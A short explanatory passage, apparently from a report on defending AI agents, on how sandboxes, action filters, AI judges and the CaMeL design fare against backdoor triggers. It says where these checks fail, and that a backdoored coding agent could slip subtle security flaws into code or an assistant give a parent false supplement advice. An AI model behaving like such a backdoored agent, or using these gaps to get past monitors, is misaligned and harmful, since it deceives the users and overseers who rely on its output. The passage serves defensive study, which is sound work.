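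A sandbox that allowed connections only to approved servers would block the download. An action filter or a human reviewer might also stop it, but less reliably, because setting up software often involves downloading programs. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the AI judges likewise could not identify a malicious data transfer from the action alone.

CaMeL's protection depends on where the trigger appears. If it is on a web page, only the reading model processes it, and that model has no tools. If it is in the user's request, the planning model processes it and may write a malicious program. CaMeL's data rules still apply to that program, but they could stop it from sending a private file to an unknown address only if somebody wrote a rule that covers this.

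Limits on actions also fail when a model can do harm through the task it was assigned. A coding agent needs permission to write code, and a backdoor can use that permission alone to add subtle security flaws. An assistant can give a parent false advice about a supplement without using any tools. Someone therefore has to check the output, by reviewing and testing the code or comparing the advice with a source that the model did not choose.
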